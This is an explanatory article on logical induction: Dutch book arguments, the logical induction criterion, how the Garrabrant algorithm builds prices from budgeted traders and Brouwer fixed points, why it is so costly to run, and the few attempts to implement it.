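# Logical induction and coherence tests for language models

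## What is a logical inductor, and what does coherence require?

A logical inductor is a computer program that assigns probabilities to mathematical and logical statements and revises them each day, so that no fast betting strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper by five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, introduced the idea, proved that such a program exists and derived many of its properties.

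Betting arguments about probability go back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, whose versions appeared in 1931 and 1937. They also underlie a family of tests that researchers now run on language models, the programs behind chatbots. In these tests, a researcher asks a model for the probabilities of several connected claims and checks whether the answers are consistent with each other.

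Both lines of work rely on coherence. A set of probabilities is coherent if it fits at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes. Coherence therefore depends on which outcomes count as possible, which is hard to decide in mathematics.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that logic already makes true or false but that the reasoner has not yet worked out. For example, enough computation would settle whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but someone who has not done the computation has no grounds for assigning a probability of 0% or 100%. About 10% seems sensible.

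Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish logical uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty about the world using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the program may still be unsure of the output because a coin toss she did not see determined the input. She has to look at the coin to learn how it landed. Or she may know exactly what the program computes, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and be unsure of the output only because she has not had time to work it out. In that case, thinking should change her mind without any new observation. Most practical problems involve both kinds of uncertainty.

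Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, works well for the coin toss but doesn't help with the digit. It also doesn't help mathematicians decide how much Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on the gaps between prime numbers should have raised their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, the unproven claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two.

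### Probabilities as prices

The betting approach treats a probability as a price. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who gives the statement a probability of 30% regards 30 cents as the fair price and will buy or sell at that price.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, made at someone's stated probabilities, that loses them money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who assigns probability 0.51 to a statement and also 0.51 to its negation. A bookmaker sells her two bets for a total of 1.02 dollars, one paying a dollar if the statement is true and the other paying a dollar if it is false. Exactly one of them pays out, so she loses two cents. If her prices were too low, say 40 cents each, the bookmaker would instead buy both bets from her for 80 cents and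 collect a dollar. He can make a sure profit through one of these trades unless the two prices add up to exactly one dollar, and he doesn't need an opinion on whether the statement is true.

Implications work the same way. Suppose A implies B, and someone prices A at 60 cents and B at 50. A bookmaker sells her a share of A, buys a share of B from her, and keeps the ten-cent difference. If A turns out to be true, he owes her a dollar, but then B is true as well, so she owes him a dollar.

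De Finetti's theorem generalizes this by showing that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), a post on a blog about mathematical philosophy, traces the original argument to Ramsey and de Finetti and splits the mathematics into the Dutch Book Theorem and its converse. The converse, that coherent prices allow no Dutch book, has a short proof. If the prices fit some probability distribution over the outcomes, every bet at those prices has an average gain of zero under that distribution. So does any combination of the bets, which therefore cannot win in every outcome.

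The Dutch Book Theorem, that some set of bets guarantees a loss for anyone who offers incoherent prices, has a geometric proof for a finite list of statements. Each possible outcome is a point whose coordinates are the truth values of the statements, 1 for true and 0 for false. The coherent price lists are the weighted averages of these points, which fill a solid shape with flat faces and no dents. For any price list outside the shape, some plane separates the list from the shape, and the plane's coefficients are the stakes of a Dutch book.

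The argument so far is mathematical, but concluding from it that a rational person ought to be coherent requires premises about which bets a person's beliefs commit her to, and philosophers dispute those premises.

### Why coherence requires omniscience

Assigning consistent probabilities to a statement and its negation is easy because their relation is obvious, but most logical relations are harder to see.

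If A implies B, coherence requires the probability of B to be at least that of A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, since a mathematical truth follows from anything, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, by the same argument her probability must be zero. Either way, the sensible answer of 10% is incoherent. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem as early as 1950.

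*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) restates the point in terms of betting, following the philosopher Ellery Eells. A bookmaker can run a Dutch book against someone just by knowing a logical fact that she does not. If she prices "the digit is a 7" at 10 cents, a bookmaker who has computed the digit buys from her if it is a 7 and sells to her if it is not, so he profits in every logically possible outcome. To avoid every such bet, she would have to be logically omniscient, meaning that she knows all the logical consequences of what she accepts. No person is, and no program could be, because no program can decide for every statement of arithmetic whether the usual axioms prove it.

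Coherence can be defined less strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's longer entry on Dutch books gives three versions of the axiom that truths get probability one. The mildest covers only the truths of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), while stronger versions cover all logical truths or all necessary truths. The mildest version allows a 10% probability for a guess at a digit of π, but it is still very demanding. A reader's comment under *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows why. Take *n* clauses, each a short conjunction such as "p and not-q and r", and offer a bet on each clause that costs one dollar and pays *n* + 1 dollars. Anyone who takes all the bets spends *n* dollars and makes a profit if even one clause is true. The bets therefore guarantee a profit exactly when at least one clause is true whichever of the basic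 statements p, q, r and so on are true. Computer scientists know of no fast general method for deciding whether that is so. The source is only a forum comment, but the argument is short enough to check by hand.

Philosophers have looked for a weaker standard. Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 to suspend the rule about implications until someone has proved the implication in question. That removes the absurdity, but it gives no guidance on what to believe about a connection that a mathematician suspects but cannot yet prove. Hacking and Eells also called for a weaker ban on Dutch books that a limited reasoner could satisfy. The logical induction criterion is an attempt to supply one.

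### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues define a market as satisfying the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

The market is the reasoner's record of probabilities. On day *n*, a function Pₙ gives every sentence of some formal language a price between 0 and 1. This record is the infinite sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, and so on, which must be computable. It is like a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a new column each day. The dated columns separate what a reasoner has already written down from what she could work out with more time. For example, she has to count the ones before she can tell whether "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true.

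The deductive process is a sequence of lists of proved statements, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, where each day's list contains all the earlier ones. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem that can be proved in at most *n* characters from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A shared database to which mathematicians add machine-checked proofs would also be a deductive process. The reasoner's task is to assign sensible probabilities to statements long before their proofs appear.

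A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. The worlds not yet ruled out on day *n* are those that make everything in Dₙ true and that handle "and", "or" and "not" correctly. This standard is deliberately lax, so a world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both 7 and 3 remains possible until Dₙ contains enough to exclude it. De Finetti's bettor had to win in every possible outcome, and here the possible outcomes are the worlds that the proofs so far have not ruled out.

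A trader is a betting strategy that buys and sells shares at the reasoner's prices. Formally, it is a sequence of trading instructions, one set per day. The sequence must be efficiently computable, meaning that a program can write out the instructions for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. For example, a trader might buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ. If φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30, the trade costs 60 cents net and is written −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. The amounts may depend on the prices. One trader compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one in proportion to the gap, which makes money from the discrepancy whatever φ is about.

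The one restriction on how the amounts depend on prices is that they must vary continuously. A sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents shows why. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying this sentence below 50 cents to selling it at 50 and above, it would trade at every price. With continuous instructions, there is always a price in between at which the trader neither buys nor sells, and the proof that a logical inductor exists depends on this.

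It remains to define exploitation. Add up all of a trader's cash and shares to date, and value them in each world still in play on that day. This gives a whole range of possible net worths. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all the worlds in play on each day, have a floor but no ceiling. In symbols, the set of values

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for every day *n* and every world W in play on day *n*,

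is bounded below and not bounded above, where Tᵢ is the trade on day *i*.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof enters the list on day 10. Through day 9, the statement is false in some remaining worlds, so the trader's worst possible net worth is -$4.50. From day 10, every share is worth $1 in every remaining world. The trader is then up $5 and gains another 50 cents each day without end, so it exploits the market.

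A trader can also exploit the market without holding any statement that is ever proved. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, spending five dollars. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, at least one of the two is true in every world consistent with the statements proved so far, so the shares are worth at least ten dollars. Repeating this trade every day exploits the market.

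A trader exploits the market only if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. A trader that buys ten shares and sells them at a profit, then does the same with a hundred and then a thousand, may win every round. But its possible losses grow without limit from round to round, so it does not count as exploiting the market.

The criterion is much looser than de Finetti's condition. A bookmaker who happens to have computed a digit of π can win a bet against the reasoner, but this violates the criterion only if a fast program can keep producing such wins. A finite loss doesn't matter, even if it is certain. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are changed to zero. Its probabilities may therefore be flagrantly incoherent on any particular day, and no finite record of prices can establish whether a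 reasoner meets the criterion.

The polynomial-time limit on traders is partly a convenience. A stricter limit would give a weaker inductor that runs faster. For any deductive process, some computable market satisfies the criterion, and the proof gives an explicit but extremely slow algorithm for computing one.

### What follows from the criterion

A logical inductor has to meet only two requirements. A program must be able to compute its probabilities, and no efficient trader may be able to exploit them. Its other properties follow as theorems, and most of the proofs have the same structure. Suppose the probabilities, which act as prices, persistently fail to reflect a pattern that a fast program could detect. Then a trader who bets on the pattern can make unlimited money at limited risk, which contradicts the second requirement.

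The price of each statement eventually settles down, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. These final prices are fully coherent. Provable statements end at 1, refutable ones end at 0, and statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute end strictly between the two.

A simple program can make the price of every provable statement end at 1 by pricing everything at zero and changing a price to 1 whenever a proof arrives. Its final prices would not be coherent, because a statement that the axioms leave open and its negation would both stay at zero, when their prices should sum to 1. An algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 already achieved full coherence in the limit. A logical inductor's more interesting property is that its prices come to reflect patterns among statements before those statements are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but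 no general proof of this exists. One can prove it for any single input by running the program, though that may take an enormous time. The price on day *n* of the statement "on input *n* the output is 0, 1 or 2" approaches 1 as *n* grows, however far off its proof may be. "Logical Induction" compares this to how G. H. Hardy, after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas, started believing the later ones before he could verify them.

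The prices also come to reflect relations between statements. If a program must output 0, 1 or 2, the sum of the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" approaches 1, even before anyone knows which is true. If exactly three statements in each group of seven are true, the sum of the seven prices approaches 3. This theorem is the most similar to the tests of language models, because it concerns whether probabilities are consistent with each other before the answers are known. It covers any additive relation of this kind, provided a fast program can list the cases.

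When no efficient method can find a pattern, the prices approach the frequencies of the outcomes. For example, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10% for digits of π too remote for any fast method to predict.

Another result concerns calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things happen. Among the statements that a logical inductor prices near 80%, the share that are true tends to 80%, provided that share converges, which it may not. "Logical Induction" gives an example in which statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and those in each block are either all true or all false, depending on whether some remote digit of π is even. A sensible reasoner gives each statement a probability of 50%. But after a large block of true statements, far more than half of the statements so far are true, and after the next block, far fewer than half may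 be. For sequences like this, the theorem guarantees only that the observed frequency keeps coming back close to the stated probability.

The last group of theorems concerns a logical inductor's probabilities about its own probabilities. The probability it gives a statement today comes to match the probability it expects to give that statement later. Very roughly, its probability for a statement, given that it will later assign that statement more than 95%, is at least 95%. "Logical Induction" describes this as trust in one's future beliefs. The exact theorem is qualified because such trust would be a mistake for sentences that refer to their own future probability.

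All of these results are asymptotic, so they describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. In *Logical Induction*, learning a pattern "in a timely manner" means that for any margin of error, there is some day after which the error on the *n*th statement on day *n* stays within that margin. The results put no limit on how late that day comes.

The paper includes a short proof that no computable function can give, for every provable statement, a day after which its price will stay close to 1. If such a function existed, one could test any statement by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and the other for a day after the one the function gave on which the price was still too low. One of the searches would always finish, showing whether the statement was a theorem. No such test is possible for a theory strong enough to describe computer programs. The paper calls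 its own algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Probabilities can be coherent, meaning consistent with one another, without being accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions, with lower scores being better. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to rain and 10% to no rain, and the day stays dry. Her probabilities are coherent, but she scores a poor 0.81. A colleague who gave 30% to each was incoherent but scores 0.29. Calibration is a third property, which requires that things given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Someone who gives 10% to "this digit is a 7" for each digit of π is well calibrated and has a Brier score of about 0.09, while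 someone who has computed the digits scores 0. Calibration is also easy to fake. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner whose 80% forecasts come true too rarely can improve her calibration record by also giving 80% to things she is sure of.

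## How does the known algorithm work, and why is it so expensive?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their program simulates a market. Each day it combines the trades of many traders into those of a single firm, then searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. Those prices are the reasoner's probabilities for the day.

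The program has four parts: a list of every efficient trader, a budgeter that limits how much each trader can lose, a trading firm that combines the traders, and a market maker that sets the prices. Each part needs a finite amount of computation per day, so the program always finishes each day's computation. But the amounts are enormous, and a useful trader may take an enormous number of days to affect the prices.

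### A list of every efficient trader

The logical induction criterion covers every trader whose program runs in polynomial time, and there are infinitely many such traders. The algorithm cannot find them by inspecting programs, because no general method can determine whether a program always finishes within a polynomial number of steps.

The algorithm's list of traders contains every pairing of a program with a polynomial, which serves as a time limit. On day *n*, the algorithm runs the program in pair number *k* for at most fₖ(*n*) steps, where fₖ is that pair's polynomial. If the program produces valid trading instructions in time, the trader follows them that day. Otherwise, the trader does nothing. Every trader on the list is therefore efficient, and every efficient trader appears at least once with a long enough time limit.

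The entries on this list don't have to be good at trading. Some never trade, and others buy false statements every day, but the budgeter and the trading firm make the bad ones harmless.

### Limiting each trader's losses

The budgeter gives a trader an allowance of *b* dollars. On day *n*, it values the trader's earlier trades in each world still in play, meaning each assignment of truth values that the proofs so far have not ruled out. Adding *b* gives the money the trader has left in that world. If the day's trade would lose more than this in some world, the budgeter shrinks the trade. It multiplies the trade by the smallest value, over all worlds W in play, of

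1 / max(1, L(W) / (*b* + H(W))),

where L(W) is what the day's trade would lose in W and H(W) is the value in W of the earlier trades. If the trader's original, unshrunk trades ever reach a loss of *b* in a world then in play, the budgeter cancels all its trades from the next day on.

Suppose a trader with an allowance of one dollar first tries to buy three shares at 40 cents each. The purchase would lose $1.20 in any world where the statement is false, so the budgeter cuts it to two and a half shares, which cost exactly a dollar. The budgeter then shuts the trader out for good, even if a proof of the statement appears the next day. A copy of the trader with a two-dollar allowance buys all three shares and keeps trading.

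The budgeter is the only part of the algorithm that uses the list of proved statements, so proofs affect prices only by changing which traders can still afford to bet. Once a statement is proved, the budgeter stops considering worlds in which it is false, and a trader that bought shares in it can bet with the winnings. Traders that buy false statements run out of money.

The algorithm does not use the meaning of the statements. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if someone numbers the basic sentences of arithmetic, the algorithm receives only a stream of facts such as "#92305 or #19666 is true".

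Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) restate the algorithm compactly in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, a paper on markets for statements that nobody can ever settle. They replace the shrinking with a simpler rule that rejects a trade outright unless the trader can afford it in every world in play. They regard the difference as immaterial, but the proof that suitable prices exist needs demand without jumps, and under an all-or-nothing rule a trader's demand can jump at the price where a trade becomes unaffordable. The original rule avoids this problem because the trade shrinks smoothly as the prices change.

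### Combining the traders

The trading firm holds a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar allowance, starting at $1. It multiplies the trades of the *k*th trader with allowance *b* by a weight of 2^(−*k*−*b*) and adds up the results. For example, the first trader with a $1 allowance gets a weight of 1/4, and the third trader with a $2 allowance gets 1/32. The *k*th trader makes no trades before day *k*, so the firm runs only finitely many programs on any day.

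The firm needs many allowances because it cannot calculate in advance how much a trader must risk before its strategy pays off. By definition, a trader that exploits the market has a limit on its losses, so a copy with an allowance above that limit trades without interference. The series of allowances is endless, but each day's computation is finite because the firm can calculate an amount that no trader could have lost so far. All copies of a trader with allowances above that amount make identical trades, so the firm adds their weights together.

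The shrinking weights also limit the firm's losses. A copy with allowance *b* can lose at most *b* dollars, and the sum of *b* × 2^(−*k*−*b*) over all traders and allowances is 2, so the firm can never be more than two dollars down in any world in play. If one copy makes unlimited profits, the firm receives a fixed fraction of them, and the rest of its copies cost it no more than two dollars. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too, and the market maker only has to stop the firm from exploiting it. The firm takes far too long to compute to be on the list of efficient traders, so it never has to include itself.

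### Finding prices that leave nothing to gain

The firm's demand for shares in a single statement varies continuously with the price. If the firm would buy at a low price and sell at a high one, the market maker can therefore choose a price in between at which the firm does not trade. If the firm would buy at every price, the market maker sets the price at a dollar, and if the firm would sell at every price, the market maker sets it at zero. Nobody can profit from buying a share for a dollar or giving one away.

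With several statements, the demand for one can depend on the prices of all the others, so the market maker has to set all the prices together. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The cube can have any number of dimensions. Each point in it represents a list of prices, one for each statement that the firm trades. The map adjusts each price according to demand and keeps the result between 0 and 1:

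new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares demanded)).

The map adds a number of shares to a price, which makes no economic sense, but it has the right fixed points. If it leaves a statement's price unchanged, the firm either demands no shares of that statement, buys them at a dollar, or sells them at zero. In each case, the firm can't profit from that statement in any world.

A trader's orders must vary continuously with prices because Brouwer's theorem applies only to continuous maps. The paper ensures this by requiring traders to write their orders as formulas that use only prices up to the current day, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and the reciprocal 1/max(1, *x*), which never divides by zero.

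A trader can still react sharply under this rule. It might buy one share at 49 cents or below, sell one at 51 cents or above, and move evenly from buying to selling in between. But it cannot jump from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents. Suppose each day has its own sentence, which is true exactly when its price that day is below 50 cents. A logical inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents, and they come so close that no efficient trader can tell often enough which side of 50 cents the price will fall on.

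Brouwer's theorem shows that suitable prices exist but doesn't give a way to compute them, and some may be irrational, so the market maker uses an approximation. On day *n*, it tries lists of rational prices one by one until it finds one at which the firm's trades that day can gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars in any world. The search always ends because the possible gain varies continuously with the prices, so some rational list close to the exact solution will pass.

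The permitted gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than a dollar, so the firm cannot make unlimited profits. But it would make unlimited profits if any efficient trader exploited the market. Therefore no efficient trader exploits the market, and the prices satisfy the criterion.

### An example with two traders

Let *p* be the price of a statement and *q* the price of its negation. Trader A demands 0.7 − *p* shares of the statement, so it buys below 70 cents and sells above. Trader B demands 1 − *p* − *q* shares of each. It buys both when they cost less than a dollar together and sells both when they cost more. Ignoring weights and allowances, the net demands are

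- for the statement, (0.7 − *p*) + (1 − *p* − *q*);
- for the negation, 1 − *p* − *q*.

Demand for the negation is zero when *p* + *q* = 1. Demand for the statement is then 0.7 − *p*, which is zero at *p* = 0.7. The market maker therefore prices the statement at 70 cents and its negation at 30 cents.

Trader A's orders don't depend on the negation, and trader B's don't depend on what the statement is about, yet together they produce coherent prices. A trader can improve the market's probabilities just by correcting an inconsistency. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this one of the main differences from standard methods of combining experts, in which every expert makes forecasts.

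The market maker does not go straight to the exact solution. The table shows the prices it would choose if both traders followed the same rules every day and the market maker tried fractions with small denominators first.

| Day | Permitted gain that day | Price of the statement | Price of the negation | Most the traders can gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | 1 | 0 | $0.30 |
| 2–3 | $0.25, then $0.125 | 1/2 | 1/2 | $0.10 |
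| 4–6 | $0.0625, falling to $0.0156 | 2/3 | 1/3 | $0.011 |
| 7 onward | $0.0078 and falling | 7/10 | 3/10 | $0 |

On day 1, the market price implies a probability of 1 for the statement, although Trader A, the only trader betting on it, values it at 70 cents. Trader A sells 0.3 shares at a dollar each and gains 30 cents if the statement is false, which is within the day's limit. Before accepting prices for a statement and its negation, the market maker checks all four combinations of their truth values, including the two impossible ones where both are true or both are false.

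Repeatedly applying the price adjustment from the proof, which might seem faster than trying every candidate, fails in this example. Starting from 50 cents each, the prices move to 70 and 50, then 50 and 30, then 90 and 50. The swings grow until both prices jump between zero and a dollar forever. Making each adjustment half as large would let the prices settle at 70 and 30 cents here, but other traders' demands can send prices spiraling away from the solution however small the fixed step is. The paper's proof has to work for every possible set of continuous demands, so it relies on trying all the candidates.

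### Where the computing time goes

The search over prices is short for two statements. There are 33 fractions from 0 to 1 with denominators up to 10, which makes 1,089 pairs of prices. For ten statements, the same fractions make about 1.5 quadrillion lists of prices, and the market maker has to test each list against as many as 1,024 combinations of truth values. The search also tends to need finer fractions over time, because the permitted gain halves every day.

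Running the traders also takes a lot of computation. A polynomial limits each trader's running time, but there is no maximum degree across the list. If one of the first hundred traders has a time limit of *n*⁵⁰ steps, the algorithm may have to run it for 10¹⁰⁰ steps on day 100. The number of traders also grows by one a day, and the firm needs a separate copy of each trader for every allowance that could make a difference.

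The budgeter then has to find each copy's worst result among the worlds not yet ruled out. With 1,000 statements, there are about 10³⁰¹ combinations of truth values. The budgeter must check whether each one is consistent with everything proved so far, by searching for an assignment of truth values to the basic sentences that produces it. The same kind of problem makes even the mildest version of coherence so computationally demanding.

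The budgeter considers only "and", "or" and "not", because a check that took all of logic into account would be impossible, not just slow. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh see this as a limitation of the framework. It makes no direct use of the connection between a claim that a particular number has a property and the claim that some number has it. The algorithm can learn such connections only as theorems about them appear on the list of proved statements.

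Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time, which they call "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which the program lists traders and rational numbers. They say they chose their definitions for theoretical clarity rather than speed, and they describe the runtime of logical inductors as "abysmal".

### How late a useful trader can arrive

Even with unlimited computing power each day, the prices might take a very long time to become sensible. A trader's place on the list determines when it starts trading and how much weight it gets. Suppose the list orders programs by length. A program of 100 bits, roughly the length of 12 characters of text, comes after about 2¹⁰⁰ shorter strings of bits. If each string takes up a place on the list, the program cannot make its first trade until around day 2¹⁰⁰, or about day 10³⁰.

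After a good trader starts, it may have to compete with bad traders that have much more weight. The first trader, for example, has 2⁹⁹ times the weight of the hundredth. If each has an allowance of one dollar and the first keeps taking the wrong side of the hundredth's bets, the first can offset 2⁹⁹ dollars of the hundredth's winnings before losing its own dollar. Until then, the firm as a whole gains nothing from these bets, so they don't lead the market maker to change the price.

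The proof does set a limit on a trader's winnings. The firm gains less than one dollar in total, and its other copies can lose at most two, so the *k*th trader with allowance *b* wins less than 3 × 2^(*k*+*b*) dollars in total. For the hundredth trader with a one-dollar allowance, that is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. This is the worst case, and the prices could improve much sooner, but the bound is too large to guarantee anything about a market someone might actually run.

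The proof works for any computable list that includes every efficient trader, so a designer could put promising traders first. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's restatement requires only that the traders' starting funds add up to a finite amount, so the weights need not fall by half at each step. But with infinitely many traders, almost all of them must still start with very little.

Better lists and weights cannot provide a general deadline, because the proof that no program can calculate one holds for every logical inductor over a theory that can describe computer programs. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time an inductor takes to compute each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to settle, but they leave its size as an open problem.

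### Could a faster version keep the guarantee?

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that they or earlier writers wanted from a reasoner facing logical uncertainty, and show that their algorithm has the first 12. The properties it lacks include efficiency and the ability to focus on a question that matters for a decision. For example, a user can't direct it to work only on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

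For a more practical approach, the paper suggests choosing a limited subject, using only very fast traders, and finding approximately stable prices with standard methods such as gradient descent, which improves an answer in many small steps. A market built from linear-time traders, for example, would still resist those traders but could miss patterns that only slower programs can detect. Using approximate prices is riskier because the proof needs the firm's total gains to stay bounded, and a method that usually finds good prices doesn't ensure that. The paper leaves it as an empirical question whether such a program would learn logical patterns well.

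However, no fast program can meet the full guarantee. Suppose a polynomial-time program could compute a logical inductor's prices, and consider again the sentences that are true exactly when their own price that day is below 50 cents. A trader could run the program to find the day's price in advance and so determine whether the sentence was true. It would buy one share if the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents once a proof settled the sentence. If it waited for that proof before trading again, it would never risk more than 50 cents, yet its profits would grow without limit.

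The continuity rule does not prevent this, because the trader works out the price beforehand and then places a fixed order to buy one or sell one. So no polynomial-time program can satisfy the criterion against all polynomial-time traders, at least for theories that can describe computer programs. An inductor has to do computations that those traders cannot.

The forum post *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* discusses another possible conflict between speed and good reasoning. A trader's program may compute a fact long before the market's prices reflect it, and the algorithm can use that fact only through the trader's orders. The post compares this to an agent that wants a rocket and simulates a better engineer with different goals. In the post's simplified model, a design works only if a hash function, which is hard to reverse, maps the design to a string starting with 100 zeros.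 The agent can easily check a design but cannot find one itself, so it may accept a working rocket that also serves the engineer's purposes.

The post suggests that a better algorithm might take account of every logical fact computed while it runs, so that no trader has information that the algorithm as a whole lacks. A reader replied that this was probably possible but would conflict with making the inductor efficient. The reader based this on an intuition related to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Neither the post nor the reply proves that this conflict exists. The proposed property is also stronger than the logical induction criterion, which lets prices lag behind what individual traders have computed as long as no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from the delay.

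## Has anyone built a working logical inductor?

No one appears to have tested a logical inductor on a task where it could beat another method. A search of research papers, the Python Package Index (a public library of software) and the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum found one program that follows the published algorithm. Its sample output covers two days and three statements. The other work consists of explanations, proposed changes and related algorithms that exist only on paper. Other, unpublicized programs may exist.

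The full guarantee concerns an infinite series of days, so running a program could not confirm it. An experiment could show whether a cut-down version gives sensible probabilities early enough to be useful, but no one has published an answer yet.

### A Python program with hand-picked traders

Alex Flint wrote *Logical induction in Python* to accompany a guide to the theory for software engineers. The program implements the daily update from the original paper, using the same components. According to its documentation, it favors simplicity over efficiency. The compressed source code is about 15 kilobytes.

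The program differs from the original algorithm mainly in its list of traders. The user supplies one new trader each day, along with one new statement to treat as true, so the program never has to work through every possible trading program. Flint chose this because the full list would have made any testing impractical, and he put the most interesting traders first in his own tests. The program sets prices only for statements that those traders use. In practice it runs the original mechanism with a handful of traders, and it would be the original algorithm if it had an endless list that included every efficient trader.

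In one of Flint's examples, the only trader buys a share of a statement when the price is below 80 cents and nothing when it is above, with demand falling gradually over a narrow range near 80 cents. The market maker finds a price at which this trader buys nothing, but any price clearly above 80 cents, including a full dollar, would also work because no trader sells. The result shows that the search works, but it is little evidence that the price is a sensible probability.

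In the documentation's sample output, the program gives "the sky is blue" a probability of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" a probability of 0 after its first update. The first statement implies the second, so its probability should be no higher, and a gap of 1 is the largest possible violation. A bookmaker could buy a bet on the second statement for nothing, sell a bet on the first for a dollar, and keep the dollar whatever color the sky is. The second update swaps the two probabilities, which makes them coherent, but they then fit only a world in which the sky is green.

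This is not necessarily a bug. The criterion allows any prices for a finite number of days, and the market maker's limits on the first two days are loose enough to permit prices of exactly 0 or 1. The output would improve only if later traders bet against such mistakes.

### What a short list of traders can guarantee

A program with a finite list of traders can still stop those traders from making unlimited profits, but it no longer guarantees this for traders outside the list. Most of the properties proved in the original paper depend on a particular trader, so each one still holds if its trader is on the list.

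Garrabrant and colleagues prove, for example, that the prices of several statements approach a sum of one dollar when exactly one of the statements is true. Their proof uses a trader with a fixed tolerance, say five cents. The trader sells a share of each statement when the prices add up to more than $1.05 and buys a share of each when they add up to less than 95 cents. It then waits until the proofs establish that exactly one of the shares pays out, which leaves it with a profit of at least five cents.

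A program with only this trader would eventually keep the sum within five cents of a dollar for that series of statements. Getting closer would take another trader with a smaller tolerance. The individual prices could also be badly wrong. The program might price the first statement in every group at a dollar and the rest at zero, even if the first is true only a third of the time, and this trader would never trade against those prices.

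Another theorem is that the price of a statement the axioms cannot refute does not converge to zero. The trader in its proof starts with a dollar. It spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price kept falling toward zero, the trader would buy infinitely many shares for a dollar in total, each paying a dollar if the statement were true. Each such trader buys shares in only one statement, so a finite list of them can keep the prices of only finitely many statements from converging to zero.

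If an approximate price search lets the traders gain as little as a cent every day, the program loses its guarantee even against the traders on its own list.

### Proposals for faster versions

The forum post *Variations of the Garrabrant inductor* suggests a way to make an inductor concentrate on one question. The program would run its traders on the chosen statement first, then on other statements at random, favoring those whose prices most influence the price of the chosen one. The post says it would probably be hard to prove that this saves time, and leaves open whether it would work in practice.

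*Bounded oracle induction*, another forum post, rebuilds the algorithm around a bounded reflective oracle. This is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs with limited running time, including programs that consult the device. The redesign makes the theory tidier by removing the separation between a trader's orders and the program that writes them. Running the algorithm would still require computing the oracle's answers, which is another fixed-point problem.

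Such proposals are hard to judge without trying them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, notes that the theory provides no "effective estimates of how much computation the reasoner will need" for a given task, and no upper limit on what a reasoner with a given amount of computing power could achieve. A designer therefore cannot calculate in advance whether a useful inductor needs ten traders or ten million to predict digits of π, for example.

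### An earlier algorithm with a time limit

Some related algorithms have clearer or lower computing requirements but guarantee less, or guarantee something different. One came a year before logical induction, from an overlapping group of researchers. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) begins with Benford's law, the observation that about 30.1% of the numbers in many naturally occurring collections start with a 1. The powers of 3 provably follow this law.

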